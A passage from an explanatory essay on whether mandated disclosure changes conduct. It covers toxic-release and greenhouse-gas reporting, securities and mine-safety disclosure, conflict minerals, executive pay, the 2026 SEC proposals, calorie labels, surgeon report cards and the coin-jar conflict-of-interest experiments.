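States also differed in how they published the inventory's data. Some released the raw figures for plants within their borders, while others turned them into reports and analysis that a layperson could follow. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp compared the two approaches in *Information Disclosure Policy*. They found that publishing the raw data lowered the pounds released but had little effect on the risk to health, and in some instances was counterproductive. Processing the data reduced the risk significantly.

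The likely reason is that reporting releases in pounds rewards companies for cutting whatever weighs most. For most of the inventory's early years, residents had no official figures that accounted for each chemical's toxicity or how many people it reached. EPA later built a model to combine the inventory with that information. Anyone judging the inventory by total pounds, as EPA did when it celebrated the 43 per cent fall, would have missed this difference.

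### What happened below the threshold for greenhouse gases?

Power plants provide a cleaner test of disclosure. Since 2010 the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required American plants and factories that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions to the EPA, which publishes them online. The Department of Energy had long collected emissions data, in a much less visible form, from power plants above and below that threshold, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare plants that had to report with plants that did not.

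Yang, Muller and Liang compared fossil fuel-fired power plants that reported their emissions with plants that did not, and Muller (2024) summarises the results in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*. The emission rate, meaning tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, fell by 7 per cent at reporting plants relative to the others. The fall was 10 per cent at reporting plants with listed owners and 14 per cent where the owner was in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Muller thinks shareholder pressure is one reason. For toxic chemicals, by contrast, private companies did better. Investors may care more about carbon dioxide because they expect governments to tax or limit it. Toffel and Dowell point out that the reporting programme was originally meant to help EPA prepare for a possible market in emission permits.

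The same study found leakage, meaning that companies move pollution to places a rule does not cover. Where a company owned plants above and below the 25,000-ton line, emission rates at its smaller plants rose by 25 to 60 per cent. Muller interprets this as companies moving production to plants outside the programme.

Leakage may also have inflated the 7 per cent estimate by raising emission rates in the comparison group. If rates at reporting plants had fallen by 4 per cent while leakage raised rates at the others by 3 per cent, the estimate would still be 7 per cent, but only 4 points would be a real cut. Power companies were also replacing coal with cheaper gas in those years, which could have affected large plants more than small ones.

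This leakage is limited in tons, though, because a plant below the reporting threshold emits at most 25,000 tons and must start reporting if it grows past that. A 7 per cent cut at a plant emitting a million tons removes 70,000 tons, nearly three times what the largest plant below the threshold emits. The programme probably reduced emissions overall, but by less than the headline figure. Muller proposes making reporting rules cover as many plants as possible.

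### Where do the two programmes stand now?

EPA now wants to close most of its greenhouse gas reporting programme. In September 2025 it proposed permanently removing the reporting duties of 46 categories of emitter, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Parts of the oil and gas industry would stay in the programme but would not have to report again until 2034. About 8,200 large emitters currently report, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026), which adds that EPA, when it first postponed the reporting deadline, said it would settle the matter by October.

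On 14 October 2026 EPA postponed the deadline for 2025 reports a second time, to 10 March 2027. It said it needed more time to consider over 50,000 comments and that its online reporting system was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over the delay on 22 October, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. The duty to report remains in force for now. Some businesses that must report have asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme, and senators from both parties have urged the agency to withdraw the proposal.

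States are meanwhile building their own systems. Colorado, which used to rely on EPA's software, designed its own forms when the federal system was not ready. Washington State is removing the 10,000-tonne reporting threshold for electric power companies, which must report any amount above zero starting with their 2027 emissions.

The proposal does not affect the Toxics Release Inventory, which has a firmer legal basis because Congress wrote the duty to report toxic releases into the 1986 act. EPA can revise the chemical list and the thresholds, but only Congress can abolish the inventory.

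## What has mandatory reporting to investors changed?

Fung and colleagues describe the American rules on company accounts, which date from the 1930s, as the country's oldest and most trusted transparency system. Unlike the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, a company's annual accounts must pass an outside audit. Since 2010 Congress has also used company reports for purposes that have little to do with investing, such as making mines safer.

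### Why the system has lasted

Mandatory reporting can influence companies even though few small shareholders read the accounts closely, because analysts, fund managers and lenders read them for a living and can lose money if they misread them. When they sell shares, the price falls. The company's managers notice quickly, because their pay and the company's ability to raise money often depend on the share price.

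Accounts are also easy to compare. Companies follow one set of accounting rules and fill in fixed forms: an annual report (10-K), a quarterly report (10-Q), and a short notice due within days of certain events (8-K). Outside accountants audit the annual figures. Investors who buy newly issued shares can sue the company over a material false statement in the offering documents without proving it meant to deceive them. Directors, auditors and the banks that sold the shares may have to pay too, unless they can show they took reasonable care.

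Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems more often weaken than improve. Those that improved had well-organised users, understandable content and benefits for at least some disclosers. Financial reporting has these features. Investors pay more for shares when they trust the accounts, so an honest company has reason to support rules that bind its dishonest rivals.

None of this prevented the collapse of Enron in 2001. The energy trader had hidden huge losses, partly in separate entities kept off its balance sheet. Companies had lobbied for decades over whether they should have to report such entities. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for the company. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives certify their accounts, created a regulator for auditors and required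 auditors to check larger companies' internal controls. The reporting system has lasted partly because each crisis prompted Congress to repair it.

Who pays the auditor matters outside finance as well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The reports went to a regulator, not the public, but the result suggests that a disclosure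 mandate gains little from an audit the discloser controls.

### Did the securities laws help investors?

Economists have argued about this since 1964, when George Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from after the Second World War. He measured each against the market as a whole and found that buyers did not do significantly better once the disclosure laws were in force. Returns varied less, which could mean that investors knew more or that riskier companies had stopped selling shares to the public. His method could not detect any benefit that raised the value of all companies together.

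George Benston (1973) compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that already published their sales before the 1934 act with those that did not. If compulsory figures helped investors, the shares of the second group should have behaved differently after the act, but he found no significant difference. The test was narrow, since nearly all of these companies already published balance sheets and profits.

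A better test became possible in 1964, when Congress extended the disclosure rules for listed companies to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers and not on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares these companies with similar listed ones that the law did not affect. Between the law's first proposal and its entry into force, shares in the companies that had to change most gained between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent more than those in the comparison group. They gained about another 3.5 per cent in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

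These gains are large, but the first estimate covers a long period in which other news could have affected the two groups differently. The authors also could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders, who may previously have profited from knowing more than other shareholders. They suggest that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests.

Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, tested the claim another way. Before 1964, an over-the-counter company took on new disclosure duties when it moved to the New York Stock Exchange. After 1964, it already had those duties before it moved. If investors valued them, the announcement of a move should have raised the share price more before the law than after it. They found no statistical difference between the two periods. They also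 found that most of the companies in the earlier studies were giving investors financial information before Congress required it.

Finding no difference in announcement returns may only mean that the returns were too erratic to reveal one. The second finding is more damaging, because if most companies were already publishing accounts, new information cannot explain much of a 10 or 20 per cent gain. The law may still have made existing figures more believable by penalising false ones, and it also brought rules on shareholder votes and insiders' trades. So the 1964 evidence gives some support to the securities regulations as a whole, but much less to publication alone.

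### Mine safety

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's law on financial regulation. Any company that owns an American mine and reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, must now disclose its mines' serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in its quarterly and annual reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the company must usually also file an 8-K within four business days.

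The facts were already public. The federal mine safety agency had been posting inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within a day. But few people visited the site, and it listed violations by mine, so an outsider had to work out which mines a company owned and add up their records.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies that had to report with mines whose owners did not. After the law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the reporting companies' mines, relative to the others. However, coal miners at the reporting companies also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information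 on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), makes the same comparison and reaches the same conclusions.

Citations could have fallen because inspectors went easier on these companies, as some apparently did with restaurants. But if inspectors had been downgrading violations, the minor citations that companies can leave out of their reports would have risen, and the researchers found no such rise. Injuries also fell, which suggests that the mines became safer, although mine operators report injuries themselves and could have left some out.

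The effect of the disaster itself is harder to rule out. Upper Big Branch belonged to Massey Energy, a listed company, so the press and inspectors may have put more pressure on listed owners than on private ones. Christensen and colleagues checked that the two groups had followed similar trends from 2000 to 2010. They also found no difference in how the groups responded to a 2006 law that covered every mine and followed earlier fatal accidents in West Virginia. If publicity after a disaster normally changed listed companies more than others, a gap should have appeared then too.

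Investors reacted to the reports. When a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger, its shares lost 0.41 per cent on average, or about $8 million for a company worth $2 billion. Mutual funds cut their holdings, especially those that promise to invest in socially responsible companies. Both reactions were stronger than when a citation appeared only on the agency's website. Companies filed these notices on different days, so the evidence is less affected by the same-day problem that weakened the early studies of toxic releases.

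Managers may also have changed their behaviour before investors reacted. A chief executive who has to certify a report listing the company's safety violations cannot easily deny knowing about them.

### Conflict minerals

The Dodd-Frank Act contained a second mandate of this kind, on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours. Companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold must try to find out whether the metal came from the region and report the result. Congress wanted to cut off money to armed groups that profited from mining.

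Unlike a mining company reporting its own safety record, a phone maker may be many suppliers removed from the mine. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, studied the conflict minerals reports of more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80 per cent could not determine where their minerals had come from, and only 1 per cent could confidently say that their products were free of conflict minerals. Investors and shoppers therefore had little basis for preferring one company to another. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not force companies to state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free", because this violated their freedom of speech.

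The mandate changed behaviour anyway, partly because many buyers avoided the region. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) compared infant deaths in Congolese villages near the targeted mines with those in other villages, before and after the act. They estimated that the probability of an infant dying near the mines rose by at least 143 per cent, apparently because mothers could afford less health care. The Congolese president also suspended mining in the east from September 2010 to March 2011, which makes the effect of the American law harder to isolate, and the data cover only the first few years.

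The estimate may therefore be too high, but companies clearly have an incentive to buy outside Congo. A company can report that it uses no Congolese conflict minerals either by tracing its supplies to a responsible mine in Congo or by buying from another continent. Buying elsewhere is usually cheaper, and it takes income away from miners who had nothing to do with the armed groups.

Mine safety was an easier case for disclosure because the reporting company controlled the conduct that Congress wanted to change, and inspectors had already verified the facts. Many securities regulators and lawyers think that neither mandate belongs in financial reports, since those reports are meant to protect investors and help companies raise money.

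### Executive pay

Companies also have to publish what they pay their top executives. This can push pay up, although one hope was that publicity would embarrass boards into restraint. Suppose five similar companies pay their chief executives $6 million, $7 million, $8 million, $9 million and $10 million. Once the figures are public, the two lowest-paid executives can ask for the middle figure of $8 million, and their boards may agree rather than admit that they hired a below-average manager. If both get it, the average rises from $8 million to $8.6 million, although nobody's performance has changed. If boards aim above the middle, the average rises further.

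Alexandre Mas's *Does Disclosure Affect CEO Pay Setting?* found that the disclosure required by the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 did not lower chief executives' pay. Their average pay rose, if anything, relative to that of other very high earners, and pay at companies of similar size became more alike. Pay did fall at the extreme top, so publicity may have restrained the most conspicuous salaries. The size of the effect is uncertain because the Depression was also changing pay in these years.

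Since 2006, a more detailed disclosure rule has required American companies to name the companies they compare their executives' pay with. Faulkender and Yang (2013), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, found that boards kept choosing highly paid peers to justify high pay after the rule took effect, and that the practice worsened at companies with weak oversight.

The result was different for public officials. In 2010, after a scandal over salaries in the city of Bell, California required cities to post municipal pay online. Mas's *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (2017) compared cities that had to start publishing with cities that already did. In the cities that had to start, top managers' pay fell by about 7 per cent and the managers became 75 per cent more likely to quit. Mas thinks the cuts reflected public dislike of high salaries more than better oversight,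 because they were no larger where pay had been out of line with the job.

City managers answer to elected councils, and voters objected to the salaries. In companies, other executives and the consultants who advise boards have the strongest interest in the figures. These are only a few studies, and executive pay has risen for many other reasons, including the growth of large companies. But the studies suggest publishing pay can raise or lower it, depending on who uses the figures.

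Shoppers might also react if they saw the information. In experiments by Mohan, Schlager and colleagues (2018), people were less willing to buy from a company when they learned that it paid its chief executive far more than its workers. American companies have to publish the ratio of chief executive pay to worker pay, but they do so in shareholder documents that few shoppers read.

### Current plans to cut reporting

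The SEC is now trying to reduce what companies must report. On 5 May 2026 it proposed letting them file half-yearly reports on a new Form 10-S instead of quarterly ones (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). An auditor would review the half-yearly accounts but not audit them (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*). The change is not yet law. The law firm A&O Shearman expects the SEC to finalise some of its main proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 23 November 2026).

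The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to make it more attractive for companies to sell shares to the public. About 4,700 companies are listed on American exchanges, compared with about 7,800 in 1997. Professional users have objected to the SEC's proposal for semi-annual reporting, as the theory of durable systems would predict. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that three bodies that represent or certify financial professionals have warned that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), Wharton professors argue that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

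Most American companies would probably keep reporting every quarter if it became optional. Fewer than 10 per cent of companies stopped after the United Kingdom ended its requirement in 2014, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*, and American lenders and analysts may still insist on quarterly figures. Companies that few analysts follow are probably the most likely to stop, and their investors have the fewest other sources of information.

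A second proposal from May could matter more, because it would weaken an outside check on companies' figures. Only companies whose publicly traded shares are worth at least $2 billion, up from $700 million, would face the full set of duties, and newly listed companies would have five years before those duties applied. The rest would not need an auditor to attest to their internal financial controls, a safeguard Congress introduced after Enron, though many of the smallest are already exempt. According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, the SEC estimates that about 81 per cent of reporting companies would qualify for the lighter rules but account for only about 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly traded shares. Most invested money would therefore stay under the full rules, while shareholders in medium-sized companies would lose the protection of the auditor's check.

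On 13 November the SEC also proposed shorter disclosures on executive pay. Most companies would report on two executives instead of five or more, and would disclose perks only if they totalled at least $150,000 for one person, up from $10,000. They would calculate the typical worker's pay for the pay ratio every five years, counting only full-time employees in the United States. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026). If publishing executives' pay raises pay elsewhere, naming fewer executives might slow this slightly, but the SEC's stated reason is to limit disclosure to what matters financially to investors. That standard leaves little room for mandates with social aims, although the SEC cannot abolish those that Congress wrote into law.

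In September 2026 the SEC also proposed to rescind a federal rule that for more than 80 years has let shareholders put proposals to a vote in a company's own voting documents. The rule gives investors one way to act on what companies disclose, and rescinding it would leave shareholder proposals to state law and the companies' own rules. A&O Shearman doubts that all of these changes would survive the next change of president.

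## When does new information change what firms and agencies do?

Company accounts have professional readers who can quickly punish a bad result, but most other mandated disclosures do not. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, compared eight American schemes and concluded that the most important condition for success is that the information becomes embedded in the decisions of both users and disclosers.

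### Which schemes worked?

An earlier version of this work, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), rated the eight schemes by results. It rated company accounts, restaurant grades and mortgage lending records as highly effective. It rated nutrition labels, the Toxics Release Inventory and workplace chemical warnings as moderately effective, and hospital safety reports and plant-closing notices as ineffective.

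Disclosing mortgage lending records influences banks through community groups, whose complaints carry weight because the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 tells regulators to consider a bank's lending when it asks to merge. Between 1993 and 2000, home loans rose by 94 per cent for black borrowers and 140 per cent for Hispanic borrowers. But interest rates were low, the economy was growing and the government was insuring more loans. Fung and colleagues cite a study finding that most of the increase in minority lending came from lenders the Act did not cover, so the threat of complaints during mergers can't explain most of it.

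Workplace chemical warnings had an unexpected effect on employers. Workers seldom used the data sheets, but 30 per cent of employers in one survey switched to safer chemicals after the rule. Chemical makers had to send the sheets to their customers, some of whom learned something about their own workplaces. The sheets might have done more if they had been reliable. Of 150 sheets that researchers checked, only 11 per cent were accurate on all four subjects tested.

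Plant-closing notices come too late to help, and much longer notice is unrealistic because companies want to keep closures secret for as long as possible. Fung and colleagues think disclosure is unsuited to such problems. It suits cases where users lack a fact, would act on it, and can make the discloser respond. When users know the facts but can't put pressure on the discloser, as when community groups deal with banks, disclosure must be backed by a rule.

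The rankings are limited by the quality of the studies available in 2004, and the Los Angeles finding on illness has since lost most of its support.

### Why do some mandates last?

A mandate that worked at first can become less effective as firms find loopholes and markets change. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, found that American schemes for disclosing company accounts, mortgage records and campaign finance improved over time, at least in some respects. The 1959 scheme for reporting trade union finances and the one for plant-closing notices hardly changed.

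The lopsided costs and benefits that make mandates hard to pass also make them hard to maintain, so someone has to keep lobbying for users after the original scandal fades. Environmental groups did this for the disclosure of toxic releases, and community groups did it for mortgage records. Some disclosers have also pushed for fuller disclosure. When scientists concluded that folic acid could help prevent birth defects, food companies asked regulators to let them say so on labels. Political candidates have revealed more about their donors than the law required because their opponents had done so first.

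Even the strongest scheme improved slowly. Congress gave the SEC power over accounting standards in 1934, but companies did not have to disclose their accounting methods until 1963. It took about 40 years to establish an authoritative body to set the standards.

Support for public disclosure can disappear quickly, as it did with medical errors. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the American government, estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year, and called for hospitals to report serious errors publicly. Two weeks later 51 per cent of poll respondents had heard of the report. Members of Congress introduced at least seven bills. Within months the effort had stalled, because hospitals and doctors feared lawsuits and embarrassment, and trial lawyers opposed the secrecy that hospitals wanted in return. Patients had no comparable organisation,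 and many never learned that an error had harmed them.

Large employers pay for their workers' health care, and a buyer with thousands of patients can demand information that a single patient can't. These employers acted without waiting for a law. By 2000, 80 companies and public bodies had joined the Leapfrog Group, which pressed hospitals to adopt specific safety measures. General Motors and Ford sent employees in several cities a guide that graded local hospitals.

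### The case that disclosure mostly fails

The strongest critics of these laws are two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) argues that failure is "inherent in the technique". *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) goes further, saying that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Their central argument is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts and the firm must report them properly before the action cycle can even begin. Suppose there are six steps in all, and each succeeds four times in five, independently of the others. The whole chain then succeeds only about a quarter of the time:

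0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

The critics also think lawmakers misunderstand how people live. Their 2014 book counts 49 disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage closing. It cites a study in which half of patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment, and another in which employees typically spent less than an hour planning their retirement investments. Even Richard Posner, a federal judge, admitted that he signed his home loan papers without reading them. Each new disclosure also takes attention away from the others.

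Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simpler disclosures don't solve the problem because the decisions themselves are complicated. The annual percentage rate combines a loan's interest and many of its fees in one number, but it doesn't settle whether a borrower should accept a penalty for early repayment in exchange for a cheaper loan. Short forms also rarely stay short, because lawmakers add to them whenever a new problem appears. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that disclosure can take the place of better regulation, and their book proposes a presumption against any new disclosure mandate.

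#### The replies

In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of this but rejects the presumption. He would have regulators test each disclosure, compare it with other tools, and repeal the ones that fail, which he thinks would remove many existing mandates. Where experts already know what most people should choose, he thinks a direct rule will often work better. For example, banning expensive funds from workplace pensions would probably help savers more than explaining the fees to them.

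His best counter-example is salad dressing. Before Congress required nutrition labels, manufacturers usually labelled only their low-fat dressings. Once every bottle had a label, sales of the dressings with the most fat fell significantly. Shoppers had apparently not realised how much fat the unlabelled bottles contained.

Another of Bubb's examples is restaurant grades, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider had described as succeeding in Los Angeles but failing in San Diego and New York. Bubb replied that the useful question was why Los Angeles had done better, but later evidence on illness suggests that it may not have.

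The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* also argues that the critics ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. But Bubb thinks the supporters are too optimistic. Fung and his co-authors rated six of their eight schemes at least moderately effective, but Bubb doubts that three-quarters of all mandates are. Fung's team picked mature schemes that researchers had already studied closely, so the eight were not a random sample.

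The critics' argument is strongest against the kind of disclosure they target, a standard document that a firm gives to someone facing a difficult choice. It is weaker against mandates meant to change how the firm behaves, which can work even if very few people read the disclosures, as with company accounts.

### Calorie labels

Calorie labels are a test of whether ordinary consumers respond to simple information available at the right moment. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research.

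People who saw labels chose slightly fewer calories. The 16 randomised studies of food choice, with 9,850 participants, found an average difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The reviewers converted this into calories by assuming an average meal of 600 kilocalories (kcal) and a standard deviation of 185:

0.06 × 185 ≈ 11 kcal, or 1.8 per cent of the meal

The plausible range is 6 to 15 kcal, and the reviewers have high confidence in the result. They estimate a larger fall of 35 kcal in what people actually ate, but have little confidence in that estimate because most of the studies behind it were short and took place in laboratories.

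An effect of 11 kcal is tiny for one diner, though Clarke and colleagues say it could matter across a whole population. Most of the studies covered only better-off people, and the main search for evidence stopped in August 2021. According to a reaction published by the Science Media Centre (2025), the review omits several recent studies, and labels need to be combined with policies on prices and portion sizes.

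The review did not assess whether restaurants and food companies changed their products. Such changes could matter more than diners' responses. If a chain cut 55 kcal from a dish to avoid posting a high calorie count, everyone who ordered it, including people who never looked at the menu board, would save five times as many calories as the average label reader.

Labels may also change behaviour without teaching people much. In a study that Bubb describes, posting calorie counts at Starbucks cut the calories in the average purchase by 6 per cent. Customers knew no more about calorie counts afterwards, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining their choices. The labels may have reminded people of something they already cared about.

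### Hospital and surgeon report cards

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from heart surgery in the early 1990s, but patients hardly used them. Studies that Fung and colleagues cite found that few patients knew about the report cards, and that hospitals with high death rates did not lose patients. Some good performers gained market share in some areas, but most people still relied on friends, family and their own doctors.

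Some surgeons nonetheless had a reason to game the figures. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 1 per cent die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10 per cent die. The expected death rate is 2.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns away ten of the very sick patients and treats ten ordinary ones instead, the expected rate falls to 1.9 per cent, even though the surgeon's skill hasn't changed.

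States tried to prevent this by adjusting the figures for how sick each patient was, but some doctors complained that the adjustment was inaccurate. If the adjustment underestimates the risk to the sickest patients, doctors can still improve their results by avoiding them. A 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues found that after the report cards were introduced, healthier patients had more operations and more of the severely ill went to better hospitals. The cards seem to have improved some choices while distorting others.

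Doctors may also improve because they don't like being worse than their colleagues. Jonathan Kolstad's 2013 study of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania found that the surgeons' desire to perform well improved results more than the prospect of gaining or losing patients did. Hospital managers and factory owners may care less about a published score than a surgeon whose name is on it does, so the result may not apply to other disclosers.

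### Drinking-water reports

Water customers have even less choice than patients, because most homes have only one supplier. American suppliers must still give customers an annual report on contaminants, and larger ones must mail it. In a 2008 paper, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that larger suppliers in Massachusetts broke drinking-water standards less often once they had to mail the reports.

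Suppliers can't have been acting out of fear of losing customers, but they may have feared complaints to local politicians or stricter enforcement by regulators. The reports also listed breaches of existing legal limits, so a supplier knew what it had to fix. The case is therefore good evidence for publishing violations of a rule, but weaker evidence for publishing facts where no rule exists.

### When does it pay to improve?

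None of these studies puts it this way, but a simple comparison summarises much of what they found. The pressure on a discloser is:

pressure = number of users × share who notice × share of those who can act × cost each imposes

A discloser that cares only about money will improve if the pressure exceeds the cost of improving, and if improving is cheaper than gaming.

Suppose a company has 10,000 customers. A new disclosure reveals a fault, and 30 per cent of customers notice. Of those 3,000, 20 per cent can switch to another company, so 600 leave. Each was worth $50 a year in profit, so the company loses $30,000 a year. Repairing the fault would cost $20,000 a year, so the company would save money by repairing it.

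But if the company can make the published figure look better for $5,000, it will do that instead and save $15,000, and customers will see a better figure even though the company hasn't improved.

Weak pressure is also more likely to produce gaming than improvement. If only 10 per cent of customers noticed, the company would lose $10,000 a year, which is too little to justify the repair but enough to justify gaming. The company does nothing only if the loss is below $5,000. A mandate that raises awareness a little may therefore improve the published figures before it improves anything else.

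Checking the figures changes the result. If an auditor has a one in four chance of catching the company each year and the fine is $80,000, gaming the figures costs $5,000 plus an expected fine of $20,000, which is more than the repair. Fung and colleagues point out that disclosure laws need enforcement like other regulations, and that nobody systematically audits the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

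The comparison leaves out several things. Companies often act before users react, as some manufacturers did when they promised large cuts in toxic releases nearly a year before the first figures came out. Some disclosers, like the surgeons in Kolstad's study, care about more than money. A single user can also matter more than thousands of customers. For example, a regulator who can block a bank's merger always notices the disclosure, can always act on it, and may impose a cost of millions.

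| Mandate | Main users | Sanction | Verification | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Investors, analysts | Lower share price, lawsuits | Outside auditors | Shares gained 11.5 to 22.1 per cent around the 1964 extension; cause disputed |
| Mine safety in company reports | Investors | Lower share price | Federal inspectors | Citations down 11 per cent, injuries down 13 per cent |
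| Mortgage lending records | Community groups, regulators | Obstacles to mergers | Regulators' reviews | More loans to minorities; cause unclear |
| Restaurant grades, Los Angeles | Diners | Lost custom | County inspectors | Revenue up 5.7 per cent with an A; no reliable fall in illness |
| Toxic releases | Regulators, campaigners, press | Threat of stricter rules | Little; plants estimate their own releases | Reported releases down 43 per cent, 1988 to 1999; disclosure's share unknown |
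| Power plant carbon dioxide | Investors, regulators | Shareholder pressure, expected rules | Plants' own reports | Emission rates down 7 per cent, partly offset by leakage |
| Drinking-water reports | Customers, regulators | Complaints, enforcement | Tests against legal limits | Fewer violations at larger suppliers in Massachusetts |
| Calorie labels | Diners, shoppers | Lost sales | Not assessed | 11 kcal less chosen in a 600 kcal meal |
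| Workplace chemical warnings | Workers, employers | Complaints, resignations | Weak; 11 per cent of 150 sheets fully accurate | 30 per cent of surveyed employers switched to safer chemicals |
| Surgeon report cards | Patients, surgeons | Lost patients, reputation | Disputed adjustment for patients' risk | Few patients reacted; more operations on healthier people |
| Plant-closing notices | Workers, unions | Almost none in time | Back pay if notice is missing | Little effect on finding new work |

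*Disclosure mandates compared. The sanction is the cost that users can impose on a discloser, which is separate from any fine for failing to publish.*

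## Can disclosure make conduct worse?

A discloser that games its figures leaves its conduct unchanged, but disclosure can also make conduct worse, or leave users worse off than if they had known nothing. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on conflicts of interest, in which a professional's private gain is at odds with the duty to a client. For example, a doctor may take fees from the maker of a drug she prescribes, or a mortgage broker may earn more from selling a riskier loan. Medicine, finance and research all rely on disclosure to deal with such conflicts, partly because it lets professionals keep the money.

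### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this remedy with jars of coins. Daylian Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the full design. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon students, were either estimators or advisers. The six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an anonymous adviser's suggested value, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed what it was worth.

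An estimator could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing for an error of more than $5. Advisers worked under one of three arrangements. Some earned more when the estimator was accurate, and a note told the estimator so. Others earned more the further the estimator's guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50, and the estimator did not know this. The rest had the same incentive, but a note in large bold type under their advice disclosed it.

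| | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

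*Average results, from Cain's dissertation. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.*

Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest gave advice about $3 above what they privately believed. When the conflict was disclosed, their advice was about $7 above. Estimators who knew of the conflict adjusted for the bias by only about $2.50 more, although the advice had risen by $4. They earned 21 per cent less than estimators who were not told, and their advisers earned 24 per cent more. The increases in advice and in estimators' errors were statistically significant, but the differences in earnings fell just short of the usual threshold.

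With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, because people tend to undervalue a jar of coins and the inflated advice offset this. But the guesses were also widely scattered, and an accurate average does not help individual estimators. If two people guess $10 and $26 for an $18 jar, their average is exactly right but both earn nothing. To remove the effect of undervaluing, the researchers recalculated the earnings as if each jar were worth what advisers without a conflict thought it was. Estimators then earned $1.89 with a hidden conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one, a significant difference.

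A second experiment in the dissertation avoided the problem by using house prices, which people were better at judging. It had 261 participants and four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed one $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice by about $14,000 more when they knew of the conflict, which was not enough to offset the $19,000 increase in the suggested price. With disclosure, they earned $0.87 per house instead of $1.37, and this time the difference was significant.

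Cain warns against concluding that disclosure is generally counterproductive. Large investors and experienced lawyers regularly deal with conflicted advisers and may know how far to discount the advice, while patients and homebuyers usually don't.

### Why did it backfire?

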